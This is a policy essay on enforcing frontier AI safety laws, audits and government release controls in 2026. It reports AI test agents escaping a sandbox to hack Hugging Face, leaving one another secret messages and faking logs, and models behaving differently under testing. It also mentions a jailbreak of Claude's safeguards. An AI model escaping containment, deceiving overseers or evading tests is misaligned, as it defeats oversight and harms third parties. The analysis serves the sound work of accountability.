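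The laws resemble one another, and Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says they appear to be coordinated. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models across the country. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to create such a standard. A large developer can handle one set of paperwork much more easily than three.

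### What a violation could cost

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, or about $1 million every 40 minutes. That comparison alone doesn't show that the fine is too small to deter a violation, because deterrence depends on how much the company would gain from that violation.

Suppose a developer's plan requires a safety assessment that would delay a new model by a week and cost the developer 1 per cent of that week's revenue. If skipping the assessment carried a one in ten chance of the maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty would be $100,000. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the penalty clause covers, would gain about $96,000 by skipping the assessment, so the expected penalty would be just enough to deter it. A company of OpenAI's size would gain $2.5 million, so the fine would not deter it even if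 punishment were certain.

The attorney general could seek a larger total fine by counting several violations. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether a company that releases a model without its assessment and sells it for a month has broken the law once or 30 times. At a one in ten chance of punishment, the assessment would cost the larger company in the example less than skipping it only if the company expected more than 25 separate fines.

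Amendments cut the maximum fine under California's SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's maximums fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even a $10 million fine would deter the larger company only if the chance of punishment were above one in four.

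A company that breaks its own published plan may also lose customers, and opponents in other lawsuits can cite the plan as the standard it should have met. These costs could easily exceed the fine, but only if someone finds out that the company broke the plan.

### The first year of SB 53

As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

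The first public complaint came in February from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without extra safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required. The two sides disagreed about whether the plan required the safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the wording ambiguous. Fortune (2026) quoted the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, calling the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no public case followed.

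In September the Midas Project complained again. OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including of whether people could lose control of a model, and the group said OpenAI had not done so for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint is easier to check than the first because anyone can look for the assessments on the company's website.

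#### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious test of these laws came in July, when AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off the agents' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their closed test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

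According to the state, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, a San Francisco news site). The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, and a third requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This fourth kind excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

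The fourth category might have applied. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to make the agents deceive OpenAI, so the state could have argued that the exclusion didn't cover the deception. The state would still have had to show the greater risk of catastrophe. A law is a poor source of warnings if it covers hundreds of escaped agents attacking another company only under a contested reading.

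Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, thought it unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell a year with no incidents from a year in which companies didn't report them. The first annual summary will help a little, though it won't include incidents that nobody reported.

#### California turns to older laws

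California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

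On its title page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

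SB 53 was written to punish companies that fail to follow their published safety plans, but Bonta led with other laws. One likely reason is that they give the state more options. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, while a court that finds a public nuisance can order the company to change how it tests its models. Unfair-competition law also lets the state treat a breach of another statute as unlawful business conduct, so the state could still raise a violation of SB 53 indirectly.

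Other authorities have also used general law. Alabama, which has no law like SB 53, is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's consumer protection laws (Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

### Arguments for and against disclosure

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), makes the fullest case for SB 53. Governments that regulate AI early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. In the report's account, disclosure can avoid both problems. Companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them. Officials check these claims and learn what a stricter rule should contain.

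A second argument is that under SB 53, developers can no longer legally drop inconvenient commitments without telling anyone. A developer has to explain the change publicly, and the state can fine it if it ignores the commitment instead. This partly answers Khan's objection that agreements do not enforce themselves.

But the same penalty also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises 30 days of outside testing before every release can be caught if it stops after 29, but it is almost impossible to catch one that promises to involve outside experts "where appropriate". The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much a company can benefit from its own unclear wording. A developer can also lower its standards openly. KQED cites an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened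 or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. SB 53 would require a developer to publish its reason for such a change, but sets no standard for how good the reason must be.

Events so far have not supported the argument about evidence either. The public learned of the July attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and of the 80 losses of control from a lawsuit under older laws. The outside investigators had access because OpenAI granted it. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

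The state is also short of expertise. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI. These moves don't make the report biased, and the state needs people who understand the subject. But an official who may later want a job at a developer has a reason to avoid antagonizing it.

Some critics think the laws require too little. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes SB 53's weaker provisions to lobbying by technology companies. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but since the attack its leaders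 have called for strengthening SB 53.

Others object to the burden. Rinehart (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute about an early version of the RAISE Act, argued that it would turn a technical problem into a bureaucratic one. He argued that the danger of biological and chemical weapons comes from access to the ingredients rather than from AI models. That may be a good reason to control the ingredients, but it doesn't help with hacking, which requires no ingredients. The cost of the paperwork also seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle for companies of this size, especially since SB 53 lets them publish the required information in documents they already produce.

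Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois act to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose facts about themselves and leaves investors to judge them. Investors read company reports because their own money is at risk, and they can sue over false statements. But the people an AI catastrophe would hurt may never have bought anything from the developer, and under these laws only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its safety plan.

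### Oil companies and their spill plans

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days, and the US government estimated the total at 4.9 million barrels.

Federal law required BP to have a plan for such a spill. The company wrote one, and the Minerals Management Service, the agency in charge of offshore drilling, approved it. The plan listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live in the Gulf, and named as an adviser a wildlife expert who had died years earlier. BP claimed in the plan that it could recover more than 491,000 barrels of oil a day. The government estimated that skimming boats collected about 3 per cent of the spilled oil, or some 147,000 barrels, in the whole response.

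Other large oil companies were similarly careless. A congressional committee compared BP's plan with those of four of them and found all five almost identical. Three of the others also mentioned walruses. Each company could tell the regulator that it followed industry practice, even though that practice was to copy a document nobody expected to use.

In January 2011, the presidential commission that investigated the disaster blamed management failures at BP and its contractors, and found that the causes were systemic across the industry. It also found that the Minerals Management Service regulated safety while also leasing seabed and collecting billions of dollars a year from drilling, that these jobs conflicted, and that over time revenue had come first. The agency's staff lacked the training and resources to question what companies told them about deep-water wells. Attempts to make safety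 management compulsory had stalled for years, partly because the industry objected.

The fines were also too small. The maximum was $35,000 a day for each violation, while running a deep-water rig cost around $1 million a day. An operator that finished a day sooner by breaking a rule could save many times the fine.

After the disaster, the Interior Department split the agency into three, with separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. It made safety management programmes compulsory and required independent engineers to certify parts of a well's design. Congress passed no major new law on drilling safety, and the maximum fine rose only to $40,000 a day in 2011. The disaster cost BP about $65 billion, nearly all of it in clean-up, damages and penalties under other laws. Oil companies today have good reason to fear a large spill, mainly because of what this one cost BP.

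### What AI has in common with offshore drilling

California's arrangements share several weaknesses with those of 2010. The companies write the plans, know far more than the officials who read them, and face fines much smaller than the savings from a quick release. Years without a catastrophe can also make a poor plan look adequate. Comparing the developers' plans for shared wording and gaps would be one test for copying.

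California's law is weaker in one respect, because no state official has to approve a developer's plan before it takes effect, whereas the Minerals Management Service could at least reject a plan. An AI failure can also be harder to detect than an oil slick. OpenAI did not recognise the July attack as its own until after the victim had stopped it.

The conflict of interest is milder. Neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the attorney general collects a share of developers' sales, but California's budget depends heavily on income tax from well-paid technology workers and investors, which gives its governor and legislature a reason to keep the industry happy. Bonta is elected separately from the governor and has shown he is willing to sue. In Khan and Roy's terms, he has an interest in enforcement and considerable power under general law, but he lacks information, and SB 53 has so far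 given him little.

Developers will probably obey the duties to publish documents, since publishing costs little and the Midas Project and others can spot a missing document. They are much more likely to evade the duty to follow their plans, mostly by legal means such as vague wording and timely revisions. A fine linked to revenue would help, as would a duty to report any model's escape from a test environment, even if no one is hurt. New York's new office could go further by using its rule-making power to set a minimum standard for what developers must promise in their plans. The clearest sign that a plan binds would be a developer holding back a profitable model because its published limits require it.

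## Can auditors paid by the companies find violations?

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety plan, but checking whether the developer follows it requires access to test results, logs and staff. Six companies have promised the White House that they will have an external auditor check this. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

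### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although both rent computing power to leading developers and train their own models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted the text (Stan, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026).

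The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Each company will therefore hire its auditor up to a month before it has standards, which it will write itself. The auditor has no deadline for finishing its work.

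Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law requires the companies to follow it. The accord only raises the possibility of making its steps law "over time". The Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials who oversee it, has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). In October the Force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

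Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). That would be a horizontal check in Khan and Roy's sense, but rivals can't police violations they can't see, and the accord sends each auditor's report to the audited company's own board. The government can apply stronger pressure through contracts and export licences. A company that openly abandoned the accord might fear losing its contracts or licences, though the risk could depend on its relations with the president.

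### What the Justice Department's memo adds

The Justice Department issued a nine-page memo on corporate use of AI on the same day as the deadlines. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo creates no new legal obligations and that the department does not intend to act as a "general regulator" of AI. But the memo cites the accord and describes what prosecutors will look for when they investigate a company. They may give a company credit for a serious compliance programme even if it failed to prevent a crime, especially if the company found the problem early and reported it.

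Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into another company's systems and prosecutors are deciding whether to charge the developer. An AI's unplanned behaviour does not by itself make its developer a criminal, so prosecutors would ask what the developer's managers knew and whether they had avoided finding out. The developer would have a good answer if it had hired a capable auditor and fixed the faults the auditor found, but a much worse one if it had signed the accord and ignored it.

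By the same reasoning, a company has some cause to fear a thorough audit, because a written warning that managers ignored could become evidence against them. A cautious lawyer might advise a narrow audit that is unlikely to produce one. The memo also matters only when prosecutors suspect a crime, and a developer can break its own safety plan without committing a crime.

State law adds little for now. Illinois's yearly audits don't begin until January 2028, and New York dropped its audit requirement. California doesn't require developers to use outside assessors, but they must describe their approach to using them and disclose how much assessors were involved with each new model.

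### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

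This system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was 473 plants in two industrial regions, mostly textile factories. They chose about half at random and changed the audits of those plants in four ways over two years:

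1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
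4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent engineers to some of these plants to compare the auditors' honesty in both groups.

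Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors had reported most readings just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. The table combines all the pollutants. Its last row divides the second row by the first. This calculation is not in the paper and is approximate, because the paper gives net figures for false reports.

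| | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that really exceeded the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within it | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of violations that auditors hid | about 65% | about 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

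The plants responded to honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution at the plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

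The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution. These plants also faced the greatest threat of punishment. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, in over 70 per cent of cases it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power. For plants less than 50 per cent above the limit, it did so in less than 10 per cent of cases. An honest report changed a plant's behaviour when the regulator was likely to act on it.

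The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because each reformed plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this incentive helped by itself. Two years may also be too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding. But Duflo and colleagues think the conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors, and they knew of no audit market without this arrangement.

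### How AI audits compare

AI audits today look much more like Gujarat's old system than its new one.

| | Reformed audits in Gujarat | AI audits in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central pool | Usually the developer; some evaluators take no fee |
| What is the standard? | Legal limits for each pollutant | Mostly the developer's own plan and internal standards |
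| Who gets the evidence? | The regulator | The auditor and the developer, which may withhold it from others |
| Who repeats the tests? | Independent engineers | Nobody has this job |
| What can follow a bad report? | A fine, closure or loss of power | A decision by the developer's board; in Illinois, a lawsuit from 2028 |

The missing standard may be the hardest gap to fill. An engineer in Gujarat could compare a reading with a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of smoke, but an AI auditor may have to judge whether a developer took "appropriate" care. Two honest auditors could disagree, and the company can then pick the one whose judgement it prefers.

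Random assignment would also need changes to work for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and learning how a developer works takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn about a client. An AI auditor might, for example, serve a fixed three-year term during which the developer could not dismiss it.

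Back-checks would be easier to copy. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests, provided the developer kept an unchanged copy of the model. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### METR at Anthropic

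METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much a developer can control even when it cooperates with an outsider. METR charged no fee, and Anthropic provided free use of its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

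METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI speeds up research a great deal, models could gain new abilities before anyone has worked out how to test or control them. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

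Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help other developers progress faster.

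This concern is reasonable, because a method that doubles the pace of research would be valuable to rivals, including less careful ones, and spreading it could make AI more dangerous. But Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to hide such a method, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive influenced a particular redaction. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

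Redactions on this scale are avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. Except where METR noted otherwise, none of the four held back information important to the report's conclusions. Companies may be more willing to reveal weaknesses in their safeguards than the methods they use to improve their models.

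#### What an outsider found

METR has published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

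In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a true figure that could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a figure of 1.97. An auditor should find this kind of gap between public and private statements, and readers of the public report could not have found it. The gap doesn't prove that Anthropic broke a law.

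In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt Claude. With annual revenue of about $70 billion, Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

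In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as the company allows.

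METR has published criticism despite its social ties, which counts against the first of these objections. The last is much harder to answer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors or redact their reports to the regulator. METR doesn't need a fee from Anthropic, but it needs access, and a developer that disliked its findings could give that access to someone else without explaining why. Evaluators also rely on employees to talk openly, and OpenAI's may be more guarded since the company dismissed three safety researchers in October, for reasons the two sides dispute.

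### How Volkswagen's cars passed their tests

An honest auditor can still be wrong if the product behaves differently during a test. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 480,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. During the test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

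The discovery came from outside both the company and the government. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. The non-profit expected clean results, which it hoped to use to argue for cleaner cars in Europe. But two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by 5 to 35 times, while a BMW mostly met it.

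California's Air Resources Board followed up with tests in its own laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but the board retested them and found that emissions were still too high. The board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

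European officials had earlier clues. By 2011, the European Commission's own researchers had found that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Yet Germany's regulator did not uncover the software. Khan and Roy's test of power, capabilities and interests suggests why, though the application here is not theirs:

- **Power.** American regulators could fine a carmaker up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for 480,000 cars, and could block the next year's models. German penalties were much weaker.
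- **Capabilities.** The American agencies had their own laboratories and tested cars already in use. In Europe, a carmaker chose and paid the company that tested its cars, and could also choose which country's authority approved them. Germany's authority relied on those results and did little checking of its own.
- **Interests.** Volkswagen was one of Germany's largest employers, and the state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of its voting shares. In the United States, it was a foreign company that sold only a few per cent of new cars.

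Germany did act once the facts were public. It ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars, and prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018. American criminal and civil penalties had come to $4.3 billion in 2017, and the scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion. The American system missed the software for about six years. It worked in the end because an outsider could buy or rent a car and test it without the maker's permission, and a regulator could then hold up sales.

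AI models can suspect they are being tested and behave differently, even if nobody designed them to. An outsider can test a released model through its public service, much as the engineers drove the cars. Outsiders can't do this with a model that its developer uses only internally, so an auditor would need records of how it behaves in ordinary work. The leading developers are American companies, and Washington and California rely on them for growth and tax revenue, so the conflict of interest is closer to Germany's over the cars than to America's.

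### What stronger audits would take

All six companies will probably announce an auditor by the deadline or soon after, because hiring one is cheap and a company that didn't would stand out. The greater danger is capture, in which auditors agree to a narrow task, find minor faults and give the public a false sense of security. That could leave people worse off than having no audits, if lawmakers took the audits as a reason not to regulate.

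Accounting has a partial remedy. Since 2002, a separate board has overseen the firms that audit American public companies. It decides which firms may perform these audits, investigates bad ones and fines the firms responsible. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the conflict of interest remains, but a lenient auditor risks a fine or a ban. Congress could create a similar board for AI, in addition to the independent verifiers proposed in bills now before it.

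A central pool would go further, and money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Paying for 20 full-time evaluators at each of the five largest American developers, at $500,000 per evaluator, would total $50 million a year, a thousandth of what OpenAI alone committed to computing power for 2026. Developers would have more reason to object to losing control over who reads their secrets than to the expense. Under the present arrangement, a developer can refuse to answer an auditor's questions and still release its model, and an auditor who asks for too much can lose the client.

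## Can a government stop the release of a model?

A government can do more than an auditor to stop a model's release. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, though only for 18 days and under a law Congress wrote for other purposes. Members of Congress have since drafted three bills that would create a standing power to block dangerous models.

### Eighteen days in June

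On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had tested both models with the government before the launch. A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation between developers and the government.

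A US company then told officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards, according to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises. The method let users get the model to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement also covered foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff.

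Anthropic replied that it couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. An internet address can suggest where a user is, but it doesn't show the user's nationality. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could then use Mythos 5 again. The exemption didn't cover Fable 5, so its users had to wait until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

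The government justified the order by citing the risk that the models would help foreign military intelligence. Anthropic considered the reported flaws minor and said other companies' models shared them. Both could be right, since the same flaw is more dangerous in a model that is better at hacking.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticises the government for imposing a worldwide restriction in private, without publicly explaining the threat or what would end the restriction. Some observers suspected the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Outsiders can't easily test that suspicion, because the letter set no general standard they could apply to other developers' models.

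The tip that led to the order was a horizontal check in Khan and Roy's sense, and it worked within days. But a company would gain from a rival's shutdown, so a government needs its own experts to verify such tips.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, as it does with chip sellers. It can send one without public notice or a hearing, which makes this one of the fastest powers any US regulator has over an AI company.

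Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person in the world. That includes a Canadian office worker, even though Canada isn't one of the countries of concern.

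A more basic problem is whether a developer exports anything when a user in Toronto sends the developer's model a question and gets an answer. Export law covers sending technology abroad and also "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases technology to a foreign national. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague may have exported it to China.

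But the Commerce Department has long held that something counts as a release only if it reveals the technology itself. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that letting someone use cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

The government's best reply is probably that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this to its models. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak, because the department treats a similar risk in ordinary software differently. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs,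 yet giving that version to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. Working code for a cyberweapon might qualify, but a recipe would not. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted whole models rather than particular answers.

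The government had a stronger case for restricting foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology. A court could therefore have upheld that part of the order and struck down the ban on ordinary users.

The order ended before any court ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that the department had exceeded its authority. A week later there was little left for a judge to cancel, so the dispute may return with the next order. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department clearer authority, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks that authority now.

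### Why Anthropic complied within hours

Anthropic had a serious legal argument but obeyed first, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the two models earned $50 million a day. Keeping them running for 18 days in defiance of the order would have earned Anthropic $900 million. The maximum civil penalty under the export statute is more than $300,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. If the department had counted 10,000 foreign customers as one violation each, the penalties could have passed $3 billion.

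The revenue and the number of customers are invented, but detection was not in doubt, because anyone could have seen that the service was still running. With those figures, even a 30 per cent chance of paying the full penalty would have wiped out the gain. Managers who deliberately ignored the letter would also have risked prison. Chip smugglers face the same law but have a good chance of going unnoticed.

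Anthropic could also comply and stay in business, because the order named only two models and the company could continue to sell its older ones. It could negotiate while the two were offline, or sue, as it had done in its dispute with the Pentagon. A start-up with a single product might not have survived a long suspension.

The order was easy for the government to issue but became harder to maintain. American businesses had lost a product they were paying for. People who defend power grids and hospitals had lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did, and the first exemption went to such organisations. The lawsuit could also have produced a ruling that made later orders harder to issue.

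Officials may have lifted the ban because Anthropic satisfied them about its safeguards, in which case the order achieved its purpose, or because they concluded that the ban was hurting American users more than it was hurting foreign spies. The reversal therefore does not show that Anthropic outlasted the government. The episode does show that Washington can shut down a model that an American company runs on its own servers, and can do so before a court has time to intervene. It is much weaker evidence that Washington could keep a popular model off the market for a year, when customers and investors would have time to organise against the ban.

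A shutdown order also works only if the developer is technically able to obey it. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

### How the government has cleared releases since

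On the day of the partial exemption, another developer announced that it had shown the government its new models before launch. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer called this a short-term step while it and the government worked out "a repeatable process for future model releases".

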